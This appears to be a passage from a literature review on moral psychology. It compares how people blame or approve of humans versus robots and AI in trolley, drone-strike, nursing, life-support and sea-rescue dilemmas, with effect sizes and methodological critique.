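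Standing by on the footbridge may also need no excuse. Students in the second experiment rated refraining much more permissible than pushing (63.3 against 37.7), while those in the first rated the two options in the switch story about the same. If most people think the agent should refrain, they have no reason to be disappointed in a machine that does. But if that were the whole explanation, readers should also have blamed the man less for standing by on the footbridge than at the switch, and they blamed him slightly more. It is also hard to picture a computer program pushing anyone off a bridge, and readers who could not picture it may have judged the story without thinking much about the agent.

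### Clear faults and loaded words

When one party is plainly at fault, it seems to matter little whether that party is a human or a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies in which a total of 628 people read stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to some harm. Readers blamed agents that had broken a norm more than agents that had kept to it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. When they blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, regardless of which was the machine.

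This is compatible with the mine studies. In a dilemma the agent breaks a norm whatever it does, so readers have to judge its reasons, and they may accept a reason from a human but not from a robot. When a driver ignores a rule for no good reason, readers have much less to judge. The studies by Meier and colleagues therefore suggest that people don't always hold machines to a stricter standard, but they cannot show whether people treat humans and machines alike when every option is bad.

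Wording may also affect the comparison, because it influences how much of a mind readers imagine the robot has. The mine stories describe a robot that "recognizes" that the miners will die and "decides" what to do. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments on descriptions of this kind. When the descriptions used mental-state language, people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed that language and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed. People gave both robots and humans more praise for good consequences, and saw those consequences as more intentional than bad ones.

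That reversal concerns good and bad outcomes rather than acting and standing by, so it does not show that the extra blame for a robot's inaction would also reverse. The researchers also changed two things at once, and either could have caused the reversal. Still, the experiments make it plausible that some blame for robots depends on verbs such as "decides". If so, results from the mine scenario may not apply to news reports that describe a machine's behaviour in more mechanical terms.

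### Giving advice instead of deciding

Starr and colleagues kept the mine story but left the decision to the repairman, with a human or robot assistant advising him. They had two competing predictions for the robot. Observers might prefer it to recommend switching the train, which earlier work suggested people expect of a robot, or leaving the train alone, which would bring the repairman less blame.

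The safest reading is that people blamed robot advisers more in general, whether the robots advised action or inaction. The extra blame was about 0.56 standard deviations for robots that advised inaction and 0.26 for those that advised action, though the second estimate is uncertain. The gap resembles the asymmetry, but the test for an interaction was inconclusive, with slight evidence against one.

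Judgments of the human changed most. In the mine stories, readers blame the repairman much less for leaving the train alone than for switching it. But a human adviser received about the same blame for recommending either choice (3.39 and 3.30 on a ten-point scale), so the leniency toward the repairman apparently does not extend to someone who only advises him.

People trusted both robot and human advisers more when they recommended switching the train than when they recommended leaving it on its course. The average ratings were 4.66 and 3.92 on a seven-point scale. When the advice was to switch, people rated the robot as more capable and reliable than the human (5.15 against 4.66), but the robot had no such advantage when the advice was to leave the train alone.

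### Less responsibility overall, but more blame for standing by

A large review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, seems to contradict all the findings of extra blame. It combined studies in which people dealt with either an artificial or a human partner that performed equally well. Across 12 studies, people attributed 0.51 standard deviations less responsibility to the artificial partner than to the human one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.72).

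A machine can receive less blame than a human on average and still receive more for one decision. In Malle and Scheutz's first study of 2016, blame averaged over both decisions was 38 points for the human and 28 for the mechanical robot, yet the robot received slightly more blame than the human for standing by. Zhou and colleagues did not separate acting from standing by, and their category of responsibility includes credit for good outcomes as well as blame for bad ones.

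The review also covers only people who took part in an interaction or imagined doing so, not people who judged someone else's conduct from outside. Someone whose partner makes a mistake may have their own share of responsibility to think about, unlike a reader of the mine story. In the nine online studies, where people imagined the interaction, the artificial partner received 0.63 standard deviations less responsibility. In the three laboratory studies, where people interacted in real time, the difference was 0.19 and could easily be due to chance.

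People can also judge humans and robots similarly on wrongness but differently on responsibility. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared judgments of a human pilot and a robot pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. People judged the action about equally wrong for both pilots, but held the robot less responsible, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

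A general reluctance to hold machines responsible should lower the blame a robot receives whether it intervenes or stands by. If robots receive more blame than humans for standing by, something else must be raising blame for the robot's inaction or lowering it for the human's.

### What separates the studies

The table shows differences in blame as percentages of each scale's length. A positive number means more blame for the machine than for the human. The figures for Hristova and Grinberg are averages of the two versions of their story, and those for standing by are estimates from rounded averages.

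| Experiment | Story | Refusers left out? | Standing by: machine minus human | Acting: machine minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Malle | Switch, death as means | No | None detected | None detected |
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Switch | No | +10 | +15 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Switch | No | +10 | −3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Footbridge | No | −2 | +2 |
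| Zhang and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Footbridge | No | −2 | −5 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, humanoid robot | Falling worker or container | No | about −8 | about −12 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, automated system | Falling worker or container | No | about +5 | about −2 |
| Starr and colleagues | Advice about a switch | Yes | +19 | +9 |

The largest difference comes from the only experiment in the table that excluded people who rejected the robot as a target of blame. They made up 38.9% of the 370 people who read about the robot adviser. If the analysis had included them all with a rating of zero, the robot's average for advising inaction would have fallen from 5.26 to about 3.2 or lower, slightly below the human's 3.39. So this result may hold only for people who think a robot can be blamed. Exclusions can't explain the extra blame in the switch story, however, because Zhang and colleagues found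 it without excluding anyone for this reason.

Where the participants came from explains little. Extra blame for a machine's inaction has appeared among American online workers, Japanese students and the undergraduates in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and some of those undergraduates showed it in one story but not the other. The number of participants matters more. The null result for the means-end story, for example, is almost no evidence about whether a difference of the usual size exists, because too few people took part.

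How the agent is described may well matter, since the clearest sign of a reversal in blame comes from an experiment about a robot with human feelings. But that is only one experiment, with small groups, and no study in the table gave readers the same dilemma about the same robot with and without feelings.

The type of dilemma is the most promising explanation, because Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping the agent, the questions and the kind of participant the same. People blame a machine about 10 points more than a man for leaving a switch alone, but no more than a man for declining to push someone off a bridge. It isn't yet clear which feature of the footbridge dilemma removes the difference. The death is a means and not a side effect, the killing is physical and at close range, and most people think the agent should refrain. An unpleasant killing is unlikely to be enough on its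 own, because the chute story of 2021 was gruesome too and the robot still received extra blame for standing by, even though people blamed intervening far more than refraining.

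## How do people judge a machine that defies orders or overrides a person's wishes?

In some experiments, unlike in the mine dilemma, an agent can refrain only by defying a superior, or act only by forcing something on a person who has refused it. The results suggest that people don't object to a machine's disobedience in itself, at least when it disobeys to spare someone. But they approve less of a machine than of a human for forcing medicine on a patient or switching off a patient's life support.

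### A strike that superiors have approved

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle and colleagues describe a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound. The agent deciding whether to launch it is a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI, depending on the version. The agent's military superiors have approved the strike, but launching it may kill a child, and cancelling it may allow a terrorist attack. Both harms are only risks, whereas the deaths in the mine are certain.

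Readers applied the same norm to all three agents, and more than 80% said the agent should launch the missile. But they blamed the human pilot over 20 points more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed each artificial agent about the same for either decision.

In the mine dilemma, people blame a machine more than a human for not intervening. Here the agent holds back by cancelling the attack, and people blame the machine less than the pilot for doing so. Contrary to omission bias, they also blame the pilot more for cancelling than for launching an attack that may kill a child.

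The superiors' approval seems to account for much of this difference. When Malle and colleagues changed the story to give the agent full authority over the decision, people blamed the pilot only 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching. So people probably blamed the pilot in the original story largely for going against his chain of command. Some of the remaining difference may exist because most readers wanted the strike to go ahead.

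It is debatable how disobedient the pilot is, because permission to strike is weaker than an order. Later papers, however, describe the pilot as acting under orders. People might have blamed the pilot more for ignoring a direct order, and the same might be true of a machine.

Many readers would not judge the machines. Only 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51% about the drone. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, relay the original researchers' suggestion that the word "drone" makes people think of a passive metal device. In the 2016 mine studies, by contrast, readers rejected the "AI" more often than the robots. Willingness to blame a machine therefore seems to depend on the machine and the story rather than on a settled view of AI.

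Leaving these readers out does not explain the result. If they had been included and had given the drone little or no blame, the drone's blame for cancelling would have been even further below the pilot's.

Malle and colleagues think that people see the pilot, but not the machine, as part of a military hierarchy. But people can take account of a machine's rank when a task makes it obvious. In Gall and Stanton's experiment, 31 people played an air-traffic game with AI teammates that wore one, two or three stars. The results suggested that players accepted more of the blame for failures when their teammate looked human and had a low rank. The study was small, and nobody in it disobeyed an order.

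### A nurse with orders to use force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues set the conflict in a hospital in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it, and the nurse's job is to follow the physician's instructions. But the nurse knows the patient could do without it. In some versions the nurse is a woman called Lena, and in others an advanced robot with a similar name. The nurse either forces the patient to take the medicine or defies the physician and leaves the patient alone.

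Readers in these experiments rated the nurse on ten statements, for example that the nurse's actions were appropriate, morally right or inhumane. The researchers averaged the answers into an approval score from 1 to 7 and did not ask readers to rate blame.

The 135 participants in the first experiment were recruited in a Finnish public library. They approved of the robot nurse 0.97 points less than the human nurse when the nurse used force, but rated the two alike when the nurse refused. A general dislike of machines making moral decisions, which the psychologists Bigman and Gray reported in 2018, does not easily explain this pattern, because it should lower the robot's score for both decisions.

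Three further experiments tested whether the result depended on something else in the story:

- **Competence.** In an online experiment with 981 people, the story described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. The robot that used force scored 0.58 points below the human when both were competent, and 0.68 below when both were incompetent.
- **Outcome.** Another 267 library visitors learned that the patient was unchanged the next day or had died of a sudden illness, with no stated connection to the nurse's decision. A death lowered approval of both human and robot nurses. The robot that used force scored 0.56 points below the human if the patient lived and 0.70 below if the patient died.
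- **Chain of command.** In an online experiment with 500 people, the order came from either a human physician or an AI. Readers again approved less of the robot than of the human for using force, whoever had given the order.

The last difference is probably about 0.7 points on average, in line with the rest. Laakasuo and colleagues report it as 1.44 points, which would make it the largest, but this figure appears to add together the differences for the two kinds of physician. If it were an ordinary difference between averages, the ratings would have had to vary about twice as much as in the other experiments.

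Competence changed how people judged disobedience by the human nurse. Readers approved more of a competent nurse when she defied the physician than when she obeyed, but they approved of an incompetent nurse 0.35 points more when she obeyed. Perhaps people want someone who keeps making mistakes to defer to a senior colleague. Readers did not judge the robot this way, and they were more lenient towards an incompetent robot that disobeyed than towards an incompetent human who did.

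Readers generally gave competent robots higher scores than incompetent ones, so Laakasuo and colleagues go too far when they conclude at one point that competence matters for judgments of humans but not of robots. However, readers did not switch to wanting the robot to obey when it was incompetent.

In a later paper, some of the same researchers say that people approved equally of the human nurse whether she used force or refused. Judging by the published test statistics, this is about right for the first three experiments described here, but in the fourth, readers seem to have preferred the human nurse to refuse. They clearly preferred the robot to refuse in all four.

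The approval score is biased against forcing the medicine. Some of its statements are about whether the nurse respected the patient's rights, was insensitive, or considered the patient's mental well-being, and a nurse who uses force will score badly on these almost by definition. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether people think forcing the medicine is wrong overall. The comparison between the human and the robot is more reliable because both are rated on the same statements.

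Even that comparison is imperfect, because the robot nurse "calculates" that it is better to obey or defy the physician, whereas the woman decides. Using force on a patient because of a calculation may sound colder than deciding to use it. The wording did not make readers judge the robot more harshly when it refused, but they may not mind a calculation that favours the patient.

#### What care-home residents said

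Before the experiments, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine Finnish care homes about the version in which the robot uses force. They most often reacted with aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over the treatment. Many became so absorbed in this loss of control that they forgot the story was about a robot.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know what she was doing to the patient. Many others said one could at least ask a human for her reasons, and a 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many were adamant that the robot itself was not responsible.

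The interviews cannot show how much people's objections depend on the agent, because everyone heard about the robot first. But they suggest that the robot's obedience to orders may be part of what troubles people, because it leaves the patient with nobody to argue with.

#### Approval and trust

*Ethics 4.0* (2023), a separate experiment with human and robot healthcare agents, found that participants saw agents who respected a patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than agents who decided for the patient's benefit. People may therefore think well of a nursing robot that disobeys an order out of respect for a patient's refusal, without trusting it more to care for them.

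The patient in the nursing story can also do without the medicine, which makes refusal easy to accept. Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier work by Vanderelst and Willems, who found that how people viewed a care robot overriding a patient depended on how it did so and how ill the patient was. Repeating a request, for example, is milder than giving medicine by force, and slightly impaired vision is less serious than acute schizophrenia. If the patient would probably die without the medicine, readers might well want the robot to follow the physician's order.

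### A doctor that switches off life support

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Unlike the patient in the nursing story, who can refuse, the man in most of its stories can't say anything. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never regain consciousness. A human or AI doctor either turns off his ventilator or keeps it running, and readers rate their approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

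In an online experiment with 628 English speakers, approval for turning the ventilator off was 0.76 points lower for an AI doctor than for a human one. A second experiment, with 301 Czech speakers, found a difference of 0.52 points. When the ventilator stayed on, neither experiment found a detectable difference between AI and human doctors. On average, people approved more of turning the ventilator off than of leaving it on, so they were not reluctant to end treatment in general.

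The decision can be seen as either action or inaction. Turning off a ventilator is an act, and the man dies because of it, but medicine usually classes the withdrawal of treatment as passive because it lets the illness or injury run its course. If we call it an action, people object more to a machine for acting, the opposite of the usual result in the mine. If we call it letting someone die, the life-support result looks much more like the mine result. Laakasuo and colleagues call the decision both "passive euthanasia" and a decision of "commission".

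For this reason, the life-support experiments are weak evidence for or against a general rule about machines and inaction. They also measured approval, not blame, so they don't show how much people would blame a doctor who left the ventilator on.

#### How much of the decision a machine makes

In three experiments, one agent recommended turning off a patient's ventilator and another made the decision. In the first two, with 285 Finnish speakers and 401 English speakers, people approved most when both agents were human and least when both were machines.

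In the published comparisons, when a human doctor acted on an AI's recommendation, approval was about 0.3 points lower in the Finnish sample and 0.5 points lower in the English one than when the recommendation also came from a human. When a robot made the decision, approval fell by roughly another half point in each sample. Having a human make the final decision therefore reduced the objection but did not remove it.

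A third experiment, with 1,154 participants, added a case in which a human recommends and a robot decides, and also asked about keeping the ventilator on. Again, approval for turning it off fell as machines took over more of the process, but approval for keeping it on showed no such trend.

In the nursing experiments, by contrast, having an AI as the physician did not make people more critical of a robot nurse for using force. It did make them more approving of refusal, and they approved most of a robot nurse that defied an AI physician. People apparently see an order from an AI as less authoritative, even when the nurse who receives it is also a machine.

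#### When the patient asks to die

Laakasuo and colleagues then gave 830 people a story about a conscious, terminally ill old man who feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks for help. In different versions, the doctor never puts him on a respirator, takes him off one, gives him pain relief that also kills him, or gives him drugs meant to kill him.

People approved less of the robot than of the human doctor in three of the four versions, including the one with lethal drugs. The difference was not significant when the doctor took the patient off the respirator, though the robot still scored 0.29 points lower (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the difference between human and AI doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, including lethal injection.

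This is weak evidence that a patient's request removes the objection to a machine. The difference between human and robot did not vary significantly across the four versions. The 0.29-point difference is smaller than the 0.76 points in the first coma experiment, but a gap that large between the two results would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The stories also differ in other ways, such as the patient's age, illness and suffering.

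In the version where the doctor never starts the respirator, people approve less of a robot doctor than of a human one, even though the robot does what the patient asked and does not have to touch him. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people object to machines overriding patients.

#### Incompetence and explanations

Laakasuo and colleagues next tested whether people approve less of an AI doctor because they assume it is worse at its job. They told 1,089 people that the doctor was either highly competent or constantly making mistakes, using the same descriptions as in the nursing experiments. When the human and AI doctors were both described as competent, the difference in approval for turning off the ventilator shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant. But there was now a difference of 0.47 points for keeping it on, which the earlier experiments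 had not found.

So competence did not simply remove the objection. Averaged over both decisions, a competent robot still scored about 0.3 points below a competent human, and this overall difference did not clearly depend on competence. Each participant in this experiment also rated both possible decisions, which may have encouraged comparisons that participants in the first two experiments could not make. The assumption that robots are incompetent may explain part of the reaction to turning off the ventilator, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

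In the last experiment, on explanations, all 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that turned off the ventilator. The AI described its method as either easy to explain, like a decision tree, or not easy to explain, like a deep neural network. It also reported that between 77% and 97% of its past predictions had been correct.

An explainable method raised approval by 0.21 points, and greater accuracy raised it too. Laakasuo and colleagues calculate that about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy would make up for an unexplainable method. Both effects were small, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation in approval. The experiment had no human doctor, so it cannot show that a lack of explanations is why people prefer human doctors.

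Many of the care-home residents wanted a nurse they could question. None of these experiments let the patient or the family ask why the machine was acting as it did, or object. Hearing how an algorithm works is different from having that opportunity, so this result does not necessarily contradict the residents.

### What people seem to object to

The table shows how much more people approved of the human than of the machine, in points on the seven-point scale. "None" means the researchers detected no difference.

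| Experiment | Forcing medicine or ending treatment | Leaving the patient as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing, basic story | 0.97 | None |
| Nursing, competent nurse | 0.58 | None |
| Nursing, incompetent nurse | 0.68 | Robot rated higher |
| Nursing, patient lives | 0.56 | None |
| Nursing, patient dies | 0.70 | None |
| Nursing, human or AI physician | about 0.7 | None |
| Life support, English speakers | 0.76 | None |
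| Life support, Czech speakers | 0.52 | None |
| Life support, competent doctor | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Life support, patient asks to come off a respirator | 0.29 (not significant) | Not tested |

Disobedience itself does not seem to bother people. They judge a robot nurse that defies a physician about as favorably as a woman who does the same, and they blame a machine that cancels a strike less than a pilot who does the same. If people believed that a machine's first duty was to follow instructions, we would expect them to judge the machine more harshly in both cases.

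The use of force explains the nursing results better. Readers judge the robot more harshly when it forces a patient to take medicine, whether or not the robot is competent, the patient survives or a human gave the order. But people don't object to every use of force by a machine. Those who were willing to judge the AI in the drone story said it should launch a potentially deadly missile about as often as they said the pilot should. The target in that story was a terrorist compound, though, and people may hold a machine to a stricter standard when it uses force on somebody in its care.

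An objection to machines deciding for other people also doesn't fully explain these judgments. The first two life-support experiments found no objection to an AI keeping a man on a ventilator for years, which is a decision about his life too, though people may not experience it as one because nothing changes. In most versions of the story, people also approve less of a machine that carries out a patient's own request to die than of a human who does the same.

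Laakasuo and colleagues think violations of autonomy are probably one part of the explanation, and they connect their results with a series of sea-rescue experiments by Sundvall and colleagues. In those stories, two motorboaters cause an accident that throws them and an innocent fisherman into freezing water. People approved less when a robot saved the two motorboaters and left the fisherman than when a human lifeguard did. Nobody had given the robot an order, and it did not force anything on the fisherman. Letting him drown violated his autonomy only in a sense so broad that it would cover almost any serious harm to a person.

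The evidence suggests that people tend to accept a machine's decision to leave a patient alone about as readily as a human's, but are less willing to accept its decision to do something drastic to the patient or let the patient die. Laakasuo and colleagues say they have no theory that predicts which decisions people will accept less readily from a machine. The competent AI doctor that lost approval for keeping the ventilator on shows the need for such a theory.

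These experiments can't fully separate how people judge disobedience from how they judge force, because the disobedient choice is always the gentler one. The pilot spares a child, and the nurse leaves a patient alone. Researchers would also need a story in which the physician forbids the medicine and the nurse forces the patient to take it anyway. People's approval of machines that disobey out of restraint gives no reason to expect that they would approve of a robot that both defied its orders and overrode the patient's wishes.

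## Why would people excuse a human bystander more readily than a robot?

In the 2021 mine studies, readers who were willing to blame a robot at all gave it about 9 points more blame than they gave a man for not intervening. Researchers have offered several explanations. Readers may see an excuse for the man that they don't see for the robot, or they may expect robots in particular to save the greater number. They may judge machines by results and people by intentions. They may also be reacting to a story that leaves out the engineers who built the robot.

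Malle's theory of blame narrows down the possible sources of the difference by ordering the questions people ask when they assign blame. People first ask whether an agent caused the violation, then whether it did so intentionally. If the violation was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should and could have prevented it. If it was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons.

In the mine story, most of these questions have the same answer for the man and the robot. Both see the train, know what will happen, could throw the switch and decide not to. Readers can still differ over how serious a violation it is for each to stand by and how good each one's reasons were.

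Readers might also doubt that a robot really knows anything, but such doubts should lower its blame, and they seem fairly weak anyway. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about an employee, a company or a robot that uses a fertiliser which pollutes the groundwater. When the story said that the agent knew about the pollution, readers generally credited the robot with about as much knowledge as the employee or the company, though somewhat less than the employee when people in the story fell ill. Readers also did not favour a weaker description for the robot, such as that it "had information" about the pollution, although they could have chosen one.

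### An excuse that readers can imagine

Malle and his colleagues suspect that people excuse the man more readily because his reasons are easier to imagine. The story gives no reason for the agent leaving the switch alone, so readers have to supply one. They can do this for the man by imagining themselves at the switch. They may picture his horror at the thought of killing someone, or his feeling that he has no right to choose who dies. Even if they think he chose badly, they can see how a person might make that choice, so they blame him less. They find it harder to imagine what would hold a robot back, so they don't excuse its decision. Komatsu and colleagues similarly argue that a human's inaction is easier to understand than a robot's.

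If this is right, people should blame the robot more even when they apply the same norm to both agents. American readers of the 2021 chute story did, although they gave the robot and the man about equal permission to intervene. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises thirteen further studies, published by Malle and colleagues in 2025, that also found similar norms but less blame for humans who chose inaction. Malle and colleagues say the evidence that empathy is the reason is mixed.

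Why people excuse only inaction is less clear. The man who opens the chute also faces a terrible choice, and readers can imagine his anguish just as well, yet they blamed him about as much as the robot that opened it. So general sympathy for people in dilemmas can't be the whole explanation. A reluctance to kill would fit better, because it makes holding back understandable without excusing someone who goes ahead.

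That reluctance should be even stronger in the footbridge story, where the agent would have to push a person to his death. But the students who read that story blamed an AI no more than a man for not pushing, even though they blamed the man enough that an excuse could have lowered his blame.

The excuse should also apply to a robot with feelings. In Hristova and Grinberg's study, readers blamed a humanoid robot that felt as humans do slightly less for standing by than they blamed a man. But they also blamed it less for acting, so they may have been more lenient towards it in general.

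Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, varied a robot's abilities more systematically. They told 347 Americans about a farm robot that knows there is a 20% risk that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. The simplest robot had no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced one had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, which it learned by making links such as "distress" with a low battery. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but the emotions made no detectable difference.

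This is only weak evidence against the idea that feelings could excuse a robot. The farm robot is not in a dilemma, and a capacity for distress would not excuse risking people's health to grow more potatoes. Stuart and Kneer's earlier experiment has the same limitation. They say their results cannot confirm the suggestion that people accept fewer justifications from robots. But an employee who knowingly pollutes the groundwater has no good justification either, so readers could not accept one from him and reject it from the robot.

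*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) suggests that when a robot does nothing in an emergency, people may wonder why anyone gave it the task. Readers may therefore blame the robot more without imagining anyone's feelings. This could also explain why the extra blame disappears in the footbridge case, since a railway AI might plausibly be given the job of operating switches but not of pushing people off bridges. However, none of the experiments described here varied the machine's job.

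### Do people want robots to save more lives?

Readers might instead apply a stricter norm to the robot from the start. If they think of a machine as something that calculates, they may expect it to choose the option with the fewest deaths. They would then see saving four people as optional for a man but required of a robot, so only the robot would fail in its duty by letting them die.

In that case, more people should say that the robot ought to intervene. Chen and Xie tested this in August 2025 with about 250 American adults for each version of the mine story. The share who found it permissible to divert the train was 71.1% for both the repairman and the robot. When asked what the agent *should* do, 73.1% said that the repairman should divert the train and 78.7% said that the robot should. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is in the expected direction, but its 95% confidence interval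 runs from about −2 to 13. People may expect slightly more of robots, but these data don't establish that they do.

The sea-rescue experiments by Sundvall and colleagues test the idea without giving the agent the option of doing nothing. In the mine, the agent can save the larger number only by acting, so a participant who blames the robot for standing by may object to the number of deaths or to the robot's inaction, and the answers don't show which. In the sea rescue, a human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either two motorboaters, who were drunk and caused the crash, or the fisherman whose boat they hit. Someone who only counts lives would choose the motorboaters, while someone who thinks an innocent man should not die for other people's recklessness would choose the fisherman.

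The series consists of seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and a web survey that drew about 19,000 responses. In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. They approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the pair. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and could easily be due to chance. If people mainly wanted robots to save as many lives as possible, they should have preferred the robot to save the pair, or at least have objected less when the robot saved the pair than when the human did.

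The type of robot made some difference. Among 186 visitors to a Helsinki library, an android that could think for itself got less approval for saving the pair than a floating drone that only followed its programming or a human. The researchers then asked another 266 visitors about a drone that thought for itself and an android that only followed its programming. Both robots got less approval than the human for saving the pair. So either a human shape or independent thought seems to be enough to make people judge a robot more strictly than a human.

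Respondents to the web survey, run with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, judged only a robot and not a human lifeguard, so their answers can't show that people are stricter with robots. When the motorboaters were drunk, saving the fisherman got an average acceptability rating of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 2.9 for saving the two motorboaters. When a motor failure had caused the crash, the ratings were 4.9 and 5.1, so respondents found saving one person about as acceptable as saving two. Anyone who visited the page could take part, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, which may have influenced the answers about the motor failure.

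Three later experiments tested the effect of guilt separately from the number of people saved. In one, 912 English speakers read that either the fisherman or the two motorboaters were drunk. They rated saving a drunk fisherman and leaving two innocent people in the water as 0.69 points less acceptable for an android than for a human. They rated the android and the human almost the same for saving two drunk motorboaters, so the original result did not recur. That result did recur among 811 Czech speakers, who rated the android 0.40 points lower than the human for saving the drunk motorboaters and 0.76 points lower for saving the drunk fisherman.

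In the last experiment, with 915 participants, either everyone in the boats was drunk or nobody was. Most participants now preferred the lifeguard to save two people rather than one. They rated saving only the fisherman 0.49 points less acceptable for an android than for a human, but rated saving the pair nearly the same for both. People do therefore expect robots to consider how many lives they can save, at least when nobody is more to blame than anyone else.

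Combining their experiments, Sundvall and colleagues found that the preference for saving two people over one was about as strong for robots (0.93 standard deviations) as for humans (0.78). The preference for saving the innocent over the guilty was 1.46 for robots and 1.15 for humans, though the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. A victim's guilt therefore mattered at least as much when the rescuer was a robot, which is evidence against the idea that people want robots to consider only how many people they save. Chen and Xie cite similar evidence from Kneer and Viehoff, who found that when resources are scarce, people are more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say that a human should.

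Sundvall and colleagues conclude more broadly that people judge a robot more harshly than a human when it violates the moral standard that stands out most in the situation. When it makes the better choice, people judge the two about equally. Most readers of the mine story think that diverting the train is permissible, so a robot could draw the extra blame by leaving it alone.

Machines don't always get extra blame for the choice that people think is worse. Readers thought opening the chute was worse than leaving it shut, but they blamed the robot more than a human for leaving it shut. Pushing someone off the footbridge was clearly the worse choice, but readers didn't blame the AI more than a human for it. The AI doctor lost approval for the choice that readers preferred, and the drone got less blame than the pilot for a choice that most readers opposed.

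One of the sea-rescue experiments is also hard to reconcile with the rule. It had only one motorboater, so the number of lives saved was the same either way. The 446 participants strongly preferred the lifeguard to save the innocent fisherman, but they did not clearly judge a robot more harshly than a human for saving the guilty motorboater. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, or that people agree more when the right answer is obvious.

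### Results for machines, intentions for people?

César Hidalgo and colleagues compared people's reactions to humans and machines in more than 80 randomised experiments. They concluded that people judge machines mainly by the outcome of an action and humans more by their intentions.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, put numbers on this claim. They analysed answers from 625 British participants about nine scenarios with a protagonist called Alice, who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine. In one scenario Alice digs up a grave without noticing it, and in another she tries to evacuate a town before a tsunami and fails. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional her action was. The researchers then fitted equations that predict wrongness (W) from harm (H) and intention (I), all on scales from 0 to 1:

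- for the human, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- for the machines, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

For a pure accident that does as much harm as possible (H = 1, I = 0), the equations give a wrongness of 0.37 for a human and 0.53 for a machine. For a fully intentional act that does no harm (H = 0, I = 1), they give 0.53 for a human and 0.42 for a machine.

In the mine story, the man and the robot both decide deliberately, and four people die instead of one if they stand by. If outcomes count for more when people judge a machine, the robot should get more blame than the man for standing by and less for intervening. The first American experiments found this pattern. But outcomes were not decisive in the chute story, where the robot got much less blame for letting four people die than for killing one.

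The equations also may not predict blame in a dilemma well, because none of the nine scenarios compares acting with standing by, and participants rated wrongness rather than blame. The equations rely on participants' own ratings of harm, too. A participant who already thinks an action was wrong may rate it as more harmful for that reason, which would make harm look more influential than it is.

Stuart and Kneer avoided this problem by changing the outcome. In half of their fertiliser stories, dry weather leaves the pollution concentrated and many people become seriously ill. In the other half, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody falls ill. The robot got less blame when people fell ill, the opposite of what we would expect if people judged machines mainly by results. The difference was significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and just missed significance when it did not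 (p = .078). What the agent knew affected blame far more than the outcome did, whether the agent was the robot, the employee or the company.

Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that when people get hurt, readers look for a human who is really responsible and so blame the robot less. But the effect may be a fluke, because the p-values are borderline and each of the twelve versions of the story had only about 43 readers. In their experiment with the three kinds of farm robot, the outcome made no detectable difference to how much readers blamed the robot (p = .42). Still, neither experiment found that readers blamed the robot more when many people became ill, as one would expect if outcomes mattered most.

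To find out why people would judge machines differently, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo also varied how they described the machine's agency, or capacity to plan and act, and its experience, or capacity to feel. Psychologists use these two dimensions to study how people perceive minds. When a machine was described as having more agency, people judged it more as they judged the human. The average gap between the equations for machines and the human was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones, on the 0 to 1 scale. Describing the machine as more able to feel had no reliable effect.

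There is better evidence that perceived agency affects how people weigh harm than how they weigh intention. Before comparing the machines, the researchers dropped the terms that were not significant in both versions of their analysis. With these terms restored to the main version, harm still counts for less as perceived agency rises, but the weight of intention at a typical level of harm barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.254. The paper's claim that people pay more attention to the intentions of a high-agency machine therefore depends on which terms the equation includes.

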